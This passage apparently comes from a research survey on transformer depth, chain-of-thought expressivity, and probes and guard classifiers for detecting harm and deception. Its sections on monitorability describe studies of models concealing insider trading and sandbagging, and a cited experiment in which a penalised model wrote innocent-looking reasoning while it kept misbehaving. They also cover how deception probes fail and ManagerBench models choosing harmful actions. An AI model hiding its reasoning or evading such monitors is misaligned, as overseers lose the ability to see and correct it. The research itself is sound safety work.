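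The Go failure is therefore much better evidence about learning than about what a fixed-depth network can represent. It still supports a version of Russell's complaint about circuits. As Wu notes, KataGo's layers don't share weights, so the network would have to learn a correct counting rule again in layer after layer. A rule that fits within the available depth can still be hard to learn.

Researchers could test the two explanations against each other more directly by training networks of several depths on many varied rings, then testing them on rings of new shapes and lengths. If depth is the limit, errors should begin at a certain length, and that length should increase with the number of layers. If the network has learned a shortcut, it should fail on unfamiliar rings of any length but still judge broken rings of the same length correctly.

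## Written reasoning and repeated layers as added depth

A Go program's search runs the network many times but never feeds its results back into the network. A language model can feed its intermediate results back in by writing them down, because it makes one forward pass per token and each pass takes all the text so far as input. If it writes a chain of thought before answering, its number of sequential steps is no longer fixed.

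### How writing adds depth

Within a single pass through a 32-layer network, results move only upwards. A token's vector in layer 10 can draw on the vectors that layer 9 produced for earlier tokens, but nothing from layer 32 can reach layer 1. Writing gets round this limit because the network turns the result in its top layer into a token, which the next pass reads at the bottom layer and can process through every layer again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. By writing 1,000 tokens, the network can therefore carry out a computation about 32,000 layers deep. However, each token carries little information into the next pass, less than 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000.

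Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens. It evaluates the gates one at a time, each after the gates it depends on. At each step, attention looks up the next gate's inputs, the feedforward part applies the gate, and the network writes down the result. To evaluate "not p, and q", it first writes the value of "not p" and then combines that with q. The number of tokens depends only on the number of gates, so a circuit in which every gate depends on the one before needs no more tokens than a shallow circuit of the same size.

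In this proof the position codes contain the wiring of the circuit, so each input length may need its own network. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) avoids this with a single transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time as it moves along a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get that position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there.

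### How many steps are enough

The power of a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the input length n. The table assumes logarithmic precision.

| Tokens written | What a fixed-depth transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every regular language, including shuffles of five objects |
| About n² | Also connection through one-way links |
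| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes log n steps of reasoning on an input of length n stays within L, and Li and colleagues tightened this to TC0 for numbers stored with a fixed number of decimal places. A short chain adds so little power because it has few possible versions. If each token is one bit, 20 tokens can form about a million different texts. A circuit can run the network on all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the network would have written. The number of versions is only a power of n for chains of about log n tokens, but it is at least 2^n for chains of n tokens, which is too many for a circuit of polynomial size to check this way.

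A chain of log n tokens is therefore much weaker than log n extra layers, which are enough to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. Each extra layer updates the vectors of all the tokens at once, so a table of which pairs of points are connected can double the length of the paths it covers with each layer, while each written token adds only one entry to the table.

With about n tokens, the network can write down the state of an automaton after every symbol, so it can recognize any regular language. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Feng and others showed in 2023 that written steps let a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem that it probably cannot solve without them. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of n, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. These include working through if–then rules with several conditions, which can be necessary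 for judging harms with joint causes. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a polynomial number of passes through a large model may still take too much computation to be practical.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that slightly longer chains are always more powerful, which had been an open question. For any reasonable length r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0, chains of length r(n)^(1+ε) solve some problem that chains of length r(n) cannot. The proof starts from a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have enough extra time. Since chains and Turing machines can simulate each other, this implies that chains of length r^9 are more powerful than chains of length r. The paper then shows that if a small increase added nothing at one length, it would add nothing at the next length up either, and repeating this step up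 to r^9 would contradict the earlier result. Unlike most results in this field, the paper's theorem doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, but it doesn't identify a natural problem that needs the extra steps.

These theorems assume an idealised form of attention and, like the earlier constructions, show only that suitable weights exist.

### Writing down the shuffles

The A5 word problem asks where a long list of shuffles leaves five objects, and each step takes little computation. With the shuffles S and T from the earlier example, objects that start in the order ABCDE become EABCD after S, then ACEDB after T, CEDBA after S backwards, and DCAEB after T backwards. Each new order depends only on the previous one and the next shuffle. A5 has 60 members, so a table of 3,600 entries covers every possible step for a list of any length.

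Li and colleagues trained small transformers on shuffles of five objects, with and without written steps. Even shallow networks did well with written steps, but accuracy without them was mostly about 20 per cent, which is what guessing a number from 1 to 5 would give. Written steps also give a network more to learn from, so they added a comparison in which training supplied the correct intermediate result at every position but the network couldn't read these results back. On shuffles and two other tasks thought to need many sequential steps, networks with written steps always did better than the comparison networks, especially when they had few layers. The benefit therefore comes at least partly from the extra steps themselves.

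A network that writes out its steps can still fail on problems longer than those it saw in training. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that ordinary training leads a one-layer transformer to follow shuffles step by step. This is the first proof that training finds a solution to a problem thought to lie outside TC0. But when the network must follow a single object through the shuffles, it succeeds only up to a constant multiple of the training length. Many different shuffles move an object from, say, place 1 to place 3, and this leaves some of the network's attention on irrelevant entries. In a simpler kind of task, where exactly one action leads from any state to any other, a network trained on short problems can also solve far longer ones.

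Huang, Wen and colleagues also proved that the network can train itself to solve longer problems. It solves problems twice as long as those it has mastered, trains on its own written solutions, and repeats this until it reaches the maximum length. With a chain of thought, the network is therefore limited by what it has learned rather than by what it can express, and more training can address that limit.

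### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Reading back text one token at a time is slow, so researchers have looked for faster ways to add computation. Two of these are padding, which appends blank tokens to the input, and looping, which runs the same block of layers several times.

Padding the input with blank tokens adds width. For example, to find out whether any three points on a map are all linked to one another, a transformer can use one blank token for each set of three points, check all the sets at the same time, and combine the answers in one further step. But the blank tokens are known in advance and go through the layers together, so the computation at one token can't use the final result from another. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems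 in TC0. Padding therefore lets a transformer do everything its depth allows, but doesn't raise the limit that depth sets. Li and colleagues' theory fits an earlier experiment in which a model prompted to write a row of dots did no better than one that answered immediately.

Looping adds depth by reusing layers. To decide whether two nodes in a graph are connected, for example, a looped network can use the same two layers each time it doubles the path length it checks. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of loops grows as a power of log n, padded transformers can solve exactly the problems that majority circuits of that depth can solve. With about log n loops, they can decide connectivity and evaluate logical formulas. With higher powers of log n, they can solve every problem in NC, but if NC is smaller than P, they still cannot handle some sets of if–then rules. In *Revisiting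 Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) showed that these results also hold for the soft attention of real models, and that extra width does not expand the set of problems they can solve.

Looped layers also share their weights, so the network has to learn the rule for "connected to" only once. This might make general rules easier to learn, though the theorems cover only what the network can express.

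Looping removes the fixed limit on depth only if the number of loops grows with the input. GLM-5.4 runs part of its network exactly twice per token, so each of its passes still has a fixed depth. Models that draft a whole text and revise it a fixed number of times also have a fixed depth. Some experimental models feed a vector back into the network instead of a token. A vector carries far more information than a token, but He and colleagues proved that a fixed number of such steps is still equivalent to a shallow circuit. These hidden steps also leave no text to read, as *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) points out.

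### One long chain or many short ones

Running a model many times and taking a majority vote doesn't add depth either. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied the problem of finding which one of two destinations is connected to a starting point on a map made of two separate pieces. If TC0 does not contain L, one chain of polynomial length solves every such problem, but a vote among polynomially many chains of fixed length does hardly better than chance. Majority gates can count the votes, so the whole voting procedure stays within TC0.

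Mirtaheri and colleagues measured the gap for longer chains using a simplified model in which each step reveals the neighbours of one point already found. On their hardest maps, two routes lead from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other, with no sign at the junction of which is shorter. Suppose there are 200 junctions and each search may take 20 per cent more steps than the shortest path. Their theorem implies that such a search is right at most 50.25 per cent of the time, so a vote would need at least 7,500 searches to be right two times in three. With 400 junctions, the vote would need more than a billion searches. A single search with twice as many steps is right at least 98 per cent of the time in both cases.

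The simplified model is restrictive, because a deep network can follow several links in one pass. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested real networks, including a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on maps of this type. Over part of the range, these networks also needed many more votes to make up for a slightly shorter chain. When they trained transformers on the connection task by rewarding correct answers, the chains gradually grew longer, although length was not explicitly rewarded.

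### What remains when the chain is gone

Even if some transformer solves a problem with a chain of thought, a given model may not rely on the chain it writes. He et al. address this using the task's ceiling, the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach. Any procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times is a shallow circuit, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. Three theorems follow, and they hold however the model was trained.

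By the necessity theorem, if someone replaces the finished chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a repetition of the question, the model's accuracy falls to the ceiling or below. The model ran many passes to write the original chain, but its answer no longer depends on any of them, so the same answer could have come from producing the replacement text and running one pass.

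If a model beats the accuracy ceiling for shallow procedures, the depth theorem implies that no shallow procedure can write chains of reasoning like the model's. For example, suppose a model is always right on random A5 shuffles, where guessing succeeds one time in 60. The chains of any shallow imitator must then differ from the model's by at least 98.3 per cent, on a scale where 100 means no overlap. If they were any closer, a shallow procedure could use the imitator's chains to beat the ceiling. Therefore, no method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens. The chain for n shuffles is conjectured to need at least about n/log n tokens.

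By the locality theorem, a shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the finished chain, because the model produces its answer in one more pass. All the work that needs many sequential steps has already happened in the chain.

The theorems do not rely on any conjecture, but they matter only for tasks whose ceiling is below 100 per cent. Shuffles are such a task only if TC0 is smaller than NC1, which is conjectured but not proved.

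### Erasing the chain in small networks

He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to write out the order after every A5 shuffle. The networks made no errors on lists of up to 128 shuffles. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the written orders, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, close to the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing. Networks trained on 32 shuffles with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer scored 71 to 80 per cent with the written orders and no better than chance without them.

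Erasing the chain also reduced accuracy to chance when the task was to add up numbers and give the remainder after division by 60. One pass can do this with 100 per cent accuracy by counting, and networks trained to answer directly learned the task even for 128 numbers. The networks trained with a chain had never learned to do without one. A drop to chance therefore shows that a particular network needs its chain, but not that the task requires one.

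Other results reflect depth more directly. Without written reasoning, two-layer networks followed about 8 shuffles, four-layer networks 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. These networks had received the correct order at every position in training, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain their limits.

He and colleagues also trained four-layer networks to write only every second order, every fourth, and so on. None of these networks did better than chance, which the researchers cite as evidence that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input. But a chain with every second order still grows with the input, and a four-layer network has enough depth to combine two shuffles in one pass. The networks more likely failed because the longer steps were harder to learn.

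### Erasing and shuffling in reasoning models

He and colleagues then tested open-weight reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before every answer. They let each model finish its chain, changed the text, and made the model answer immediately. The tests used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard American school math competition.

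Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the MATH-500 scores of four models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by 52 to 60 percentage points. The score of the largest, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. With no usable chain, the models still solved 13 to 33 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, and the largest solved the most. The pattern was the same in models that had undergone further reinforcement learning, even when the rewards were random.

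Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its individual tokens did as much damage as erasing the chain. Accuracy then fell to zero on AIME and to 33 per cent on MATH-500, although the correct answer still appeared somewhere in 33 to 45 per cent of the scrambled texts. Shuffling sentences probably does little harm because some sentence already states the answer, and one pass is enough to find it. Results from shortened chains support this explanation. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its chain on AIME 2024, it solved 33 per cent of the problems, and that half already contained the answer in 38 per cent of cases.

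He and colleagues say accuracy drops when tokens are scrambled because the model would have to put them back in order, which takes many sequential steps. A simpler explanation is that scrambling removes the information about which of the many numbers in the text is the answer. Their own theory also gives a reason not to read much into the drop, since they describe two networks that write identical chains, one of which keeps its full accuracy after shuffling while the other falls almost to chance.

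The results on erasing are weaker evidence about depth than they look, because nobody knows the ceiling for MATH-500 or AIME. If it were high enough, the necessity theorem would allow no drop at all. He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models the A5 problem in words, as an object that someone turns several times. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-32B was right 62 per cent of the time after 4 rotations and 7.5 per cent after 12. Without reasoning, no model was right more than 3 per cent of the time, even after 4 rotations. Depth can't explain that failure, since small four-layer networks can follow 30 rotations. The large models had not learned to do the task in one pass. They did just as badly without reasoning on versions whose ceiling is 100 per cent.

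### Hard problems without visible reasoning

Recent models can increasingly solve problems without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening, including the need to write reasoning down. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links such gains to better text prediction in the first stage of training and to some changes in network design.

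This doesn't contradict the theorems, which limit what a fixed network can do as inputs grow without end. A competition problem has a fixed size, and the minutes a student spends on it are a poor measure of how many steps must happen in sequence. A network can try several approaches in parallel where a student tries one at a time, and it can recall facts the student may have to rediscover. Models also started far below what their depth allows, as Qwen3-32B's failure with 4 rotations and Kurtulush's tests on word problems show, so training can improve their results a great deal before depth becomes the obstacle. A counterexample would be a network of fixed depth that follows lists of A5 shuffles of any length without writing.

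The depth limit partly helps oversight, because it forces a model to write out long reasoning in text that others can read. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites work by Brown-Cohen and others that bounds how much sequential computation a transformer can do without writing it down. It also cites a finding by Emmons and others that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks that require a chain of thought. As models do more within a single pass, fewer tasks require a chain of thought.

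### What a safety judgement needs from the chain

In principle, a model that writes out its reasoning can judge harm and deception in cases far too deep for one pass. A case with a hundred events in a row might take a few thousand tokens, which current models can easily write. Whether the judgement is right depends on how the model uses the written steps.

A model must first detect that it needs extra steps. Most of the theorems set the number of steps as a function of the input's length, but a real model determines when to stop. A description of a valve in a boiler room doesn't show how many causal links lie between opening the valve and an injury. If a model stops after three links without finding an injury, it will probably conclude that opening the valve is harmless. Stopping too early therefore tends to make a model miss harms, which is more dangerous than raising false alarms, and an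 adversary can encourage early stopping by making a case look routine. Some systems can't take extra steps at all. Jev, a commercial model mentioned by He and colleagues, answers in a single pass, and its intended uses include guardrails, which filter what other models read or write.

The steps also have to be correct. If each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, a chain of 1,000 steps is free of errors only 37 per cent of the time. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that the reasoning behind models' correct answers to school mathematics problems often contains invalid steps, and more often on harder problems. KataGo's losses at ten million visits per move show that extra computation alone doesn't correct a wrong rule.

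A chain can improve the answer without giving the true reasons for it. The theorems of He and colleagues apply equally to chains that are misleading or unreadable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes the chain as something a model learns in order to produce its output, like any other internal representation, and shows that suitable training can make it more informative to a monitor. Other training can make it less informative. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites an experiment by Baker and others in which penalising bad reasoning led a model to write an innocent-looking chain while it kept misbehaving.

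Under the theorems, a model needs written reasoning only for tasks it can't compute in a single pass, and many decisions that matter for safety are probably not among them. The seller who lies about the well can see without a long calculation that honesty would lose the sale. A model in the same position could decide to lie within one pass and then write a plausible justification, and the depth limit would not prevent this.

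Checking a chain can take much less depth than writing it, which offers a partial remedy. As He and colleagues point out, a single pass can grade a chain if each step follows from the question and a few earlier steps. The grader checks all the steps in parallel and combines the results with one AND. But if the chain skips a stretch that needs many sequential steps, a one-pass grader can't fill it in.

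The model can also show that an act is harmless in this checkable form. It lists everything the act leads to, and the checker confirms that no statement in the case leads from listed events to an unlisted one. For the valve, the list contains the open valve, the flooded cellar, the shorted pump and the loss of cooling. Scalding is not on the list, and no statement adds to it, so opening the valve is harmless. If the case also includes the sentence "without cooling, the boiler overheats", the check fails at that sentence, because the loss of cooling is on the list and the overheating is not. The method also works for joint causes, since each statement can have several conditions. If a list passes the check, its conclusion holds regardless of why the model wrote it, provided that the description of the case includes every relevant causal link.

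## Measurements of harm and deception inside language models

Problems about shuffles, connected points and rings of stones are convenient tests because they have exact answers, but they are only substitutes for the concepts that safety depends on. Researchers have also studied harm and deception directly. Some look inside a language model for a signal that tracks one of these concepts, and others count the errors the model makes when it judges cases.

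### How a probe works

At each layer, a language model computes a vector h for every token. A linear probe turns this vector into one number, w · h + b. Training on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, sets the weights w and the constant b without changing the language model. Because the probe adds only a single weighted sum, the layers below it must have done nearly all the computation needed to separate the examples. If a probe on layer 20 separates the test cases, 20 layers were enough to distinguish those cases.

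The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe gets 1, random guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gets 0.

A high score doesn't show which property a probe detects, because several properties may coincide in the examples. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit that the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. For an ally, the bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials may track either one.

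Jayabahu trained such a probe on the last layer of a Gemma model that had learned to deceive rivals. Its AUROC on rival trials was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the truth was still readable from them. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two properties. In another model, two probes that were both perfect on new ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

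### Deception probes on new kinds of cases

The best-known deception probe comes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, another to pretend to be a deceptive one, and the same factual statement follows both. The probe is trained to distinguish which prompt came before the statement. Training skips the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true. The probe scored above 0.96 on tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, although nothing in its training resembled either case.

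Natarajan and colleagues applied the same design to a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and ten datasets. The average score was 0.689. The probe reached 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on cases where the model contradicted a known fact under pressure. They tried many other wordings of the two prompts, and the best single wording raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset with hindsight raised it to 0.797. Probes trained on a dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the model's activations nearly always separated honest answers from deceptive ones, but not along the direction the general probe learned.

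*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found the same in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe trained on role-played deception scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets of insider-trading cases and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on those sets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. Yoo and Skapars broke the training activations into 100 directions and used labelled target examples to pick the 8 to 15 that transferred best. A probe trained on role-play but restricted to directions chosen this way scored 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.832 on sandbagging. When a language model picked the directions from verbal descriptions, without target examples, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

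*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes. Three were perfect on cases like those in training, and the best probe scored 0.992 on one new set. However, that set resembled the training data in an important way, since the honest and deceptive examples in both had identical answers and differed only in the prompt. On role-played deception, no probe scored above 0.706, whereas Apollo's probe had reached 0.964 with a 70-billion-parameter model. Model size may explain part of this difference.

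Prompts can also reveal the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, which sometimes answered as an ordinary assistant and sometimes played a character who denies basic facts, such as a flat-earther. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Apollo's probe scored 0.862 on these answers. The probe's score fell to 0.438 when true and false answers both followed the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label. Two older probes stayed close to 0.9.

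To find out what the probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues tested them on answers that were either true or followed the instructions, but not both. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. Apollo's probe scored 0.170, so it mostly ranked true answers that broke the instructions as less honest than false answers that followed them. They then trained a probe on data that included examples where following the instructions requires a false answer. It scored 0.976 on the persona test, though they expect that other misleading properties remain to be found.

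The test counts a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. But the formal definition of deception requires an intent to cause a false belief, and a user who asks the model to play a flat-earther is not deceived when it says the Earth is flat. A probe for the intent to deceive could therefore fail this test even if it detects deception correctly. The probe's low score on the arithmetic question is harder to explain this way.

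Even a probe with a high AUROC may not be accurate enough for routine monitoring. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents at work, and the probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. When the alarm was set to go off on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the records that contained falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. Even the 2 per cent setting would produce 200 false alarms in a log of 10,000 neutral turns. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records, so the result concerns how a model represents deceptive text that it reads, not what happens inside the model that deceives.

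### Harmfulness, refusal and surface cues

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, so a probe for harm might only detect that the model is about to refuse. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished the two by comparing cases where the model refused a harmless request or accepted a harmful one. At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the fixed text that closes the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

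Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations while asking the model whether a request to make a cake could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". This is stronger evidence than a probe's score because it shows that the model uses the signal when it judges harm. *HARC* (2026) also reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

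A model that does something harmful may still have represented the harm correctly. In *ManagerBench* (2025), many models chose harmful actions to meet their goals, even though their ratings of the options' harmfulness broadly matched human ratings. Such failures come from how a model acts on its judgement of harm, so adding depth to improve that judgement would not fix them.

Probes for harmfulness can miss harmful requests that differ from their training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were over 98 per cent accurate on new requests from the same collections, but caught between 0 and 43 per cent of harmful requests from two other collections. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, with 84 to 100 per cent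 accuracy.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent, such as "bread" for "bomb", while keeping the sentence structure. The probes labelled most of these harmless requests as harmful, but their accuracy largely recovered when the same requests were rephrased. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. These probes had learned to detect phrasing and vocabulary, but this doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, because a model can represent harmfulness even when a badly chosen training set makes the probe detect something else.

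### Larger models and extra loops

If abstract concepts were too deep for small networks, they might become readable only in larger ones. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) report such a pattern in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*. They gave models of several sizes short descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant events and trained probes to tell the two apart. Probes were clearly more accurate in models whose vectors have more than about 2,000 numbers. In the last layer, the two kinds of description formed separate clusters only in models whose vectors have more than 3,000.

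Teo and colleagues used emotion in this experiment as a stand-in for safety because they considered it similarly complex. They compared models by width, but the models also differed in depth and training. The clusters overlapped in some models, including the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, but were separate in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, so too few layers can't explain the difference between those two. Greater size doesn't always help either. The harmfulness probes of Wang, Wei and colleagues carried over to new collections even less well in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in an eight-billion-parameter one.

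Looped models make the effect of depth easier to isolate, because they can run the same layers more times without changing the weights. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tested two such models on 330 harmful prompts. With more loops, the models separated harmful from benign prompts more clearly and gave fewer unsafe answers. Both improvements continued up to eight loops, although the models were trained with only four. Most of the unsafe answers came from prompts near the boundary between the two groups.

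Extra depth therefore improved these models' judgements of harm, but not necessarily because the judgements needed long computations. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model of the same family, a simple classifier could already tell harmful from harmless prompts after one loop. The later loops may have sharpened a distinction the model had already made. None of the prompts required the model to follow a causal chain of known length.

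### Belief questions as nesting deepens

Researchers have varied the number of levels in questions about beliefs about beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that many existing questions are easier than they look. For example, a question might ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four saw the cake's last move together, that event alone gives the answer, and the names can be ignored.

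To rule this out, You and colleagues required a different event to determine the answer at each level. For example, Amy and Ben see a cake go into a cupboard, Ben leaves, and Amy moves the cake to the fridge. The move determines where Amy thinks the cake is, while its earlier placement in the cupboard determines where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is. In an older benchmark called Hi-ToM, only 2.5 per cent of the four-level questions met this requirement.

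You and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that do. The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The chain-of-thought results cover only stories told as prose, while the direct-answer results also cover dialogues, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

| Levels of belief | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
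| 1 | 73.5% | 90.3% | – |
| 2 | 44.6% | 62.0% | – |
| 3 | 43.6% | 49.8% | – |
| 4 | 20.0% | 39.3% | 60.5% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 34.8% | 57.9% |

Accuracy falls as nesting deepens and rises when the model writes out its reasoning, as the depth argument predicts. But four levels are too few for the depth limit to be the cause, since a network could join the levels in pairs and finish in two rounds. The questions may not need even two rounds, because the answer depends only on the latest event that the whole chain of people covers, and a network could check every event in parallel. You et al. say that their measure doesn't establish how much computation a question needs.

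The errors look more like the result of a shortcut. You et al. tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, on questions with four levels of nested belief. They found that 75 per cent of Gemma's wrong answers and 50 per cent of Qwen's were correct answers to a question with fewer levels, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. Hiding individual paragraphs of the story showed that these answers usually depended on the paragraph that settles the easier question.

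You and colleagues then divided the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model recorded who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it, and the program worked out the nested beliefs. Without extended thinking, average accuracy rose to 70.3 per cent at four levels and 81.0 per cent at five. When the program received correct records for 90 of the questions, it answered them all correctly, so the remaining errors on those questions came from reading the story. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well when they applied the program's rules themselves, which shows that their difficulty was in finding the right procedure, not in carrying it out. The other two models did much worse.

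People find these questions hard too. In a small trial with three stories, they answered 6.7 per cent of the four-level questions correctly, though they could not reread the stories.

### The missing test for harm

Nobody appears to have published a test of how accurately models judge harm as the causal chain gets longer. The nearest studies vary something else or hold the length fixed:

- *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) uses 100 prompts that look innocent but could lead to harm if someone acts on the model's answer. It doesn't grade them by the number of causal links.
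- *AURA* (2025) labels the risk at each step of a response, but every response has seven steps. Models made more errors on steps 2 to 4 than at either end.
- *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that models refuse less often when they have to infer a harmful aim from scattered pieces than when a request states it. This varies the work of understanding the request, not the number of links between an act and an injury.

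An experiment could fill this gap with statements like those about the valve and the boiler. Each case would contain two chains of equal length, one starting from an action that someone performs and the other from an event that doesn't happen. One chain would end in an injury and the other in something harmless. Each case would have a twin in which the chains swap all their links after some point, so that the action leads to the other ending. Each event would have the same number of causes and effects in both versions, and the wording would be nearly identical, so a model couldn't tell the versions apart by counting alarming words or looking for an event without a cause. With the statements in random order, it would have to follow the links.

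The experiment should also vary how the causes combine. With single causes, a modest number of layers is enough, so errors would suggest that the model had failed to learn. With joint causes, an 80-layer model might have too few layers for chains of more than 80 steps. Researchers would need to train the models on such cases first, because an untrained model might fail only from unfamiliarity with the format.

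They could then compare versions of a model with different numbers of layers or loops, and let each answer immediately, after blank tokens, or after written reasoning. As in the test proposed for Go rings, the lengths at which errors begin would show whether depth or a learned shortcut causes them. If depth is the limit, written reasoning should also help much more than blank tokens. Rewriting the same cases without any harm, as "A leads to B", would show whether the difficulty is specific to harm. They could test a probe for harmfulness the same way. If it tracks harm and not wording, its reading should change between a case and its twin.

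### Safety classifiers with and without reasoning

Developers often use a separate classifier, called a guard, to label requests to a language model and its answers as safe or unsafe. Some guards produce a label in one forward pass, and others write out their reasoning first. If judging harm takes more steps than one pass allows, the guards that reason first should be more accurate.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons from a written policy that a developer supplies. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model receives several policies at once and has to label a text correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded on 46.3 per cent of the texts, compared with 32.5 per cent for the general model it came from, 43.2 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2 per cent for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner.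 All of these models can reason before answering, so the differences are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. According to the same document, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing, up to 16 per cent of the total in some of OpenAI's launches, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and pass it to the Safety Reasoner.

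In a controlled comparison, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found no gain from reasoning. Na trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on 127,465 examples as a guard that flags harmful items, once with written reasoning before the verdict and once without. The guard's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Reasoning took about a hundred forward passes per verdict instead of one. A one-pass classifier a third of the size, with a different design, scored 82.90. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, it caught 44.8 per cent of harmful items, compared with 10.1 per cent for a reasoning guard.

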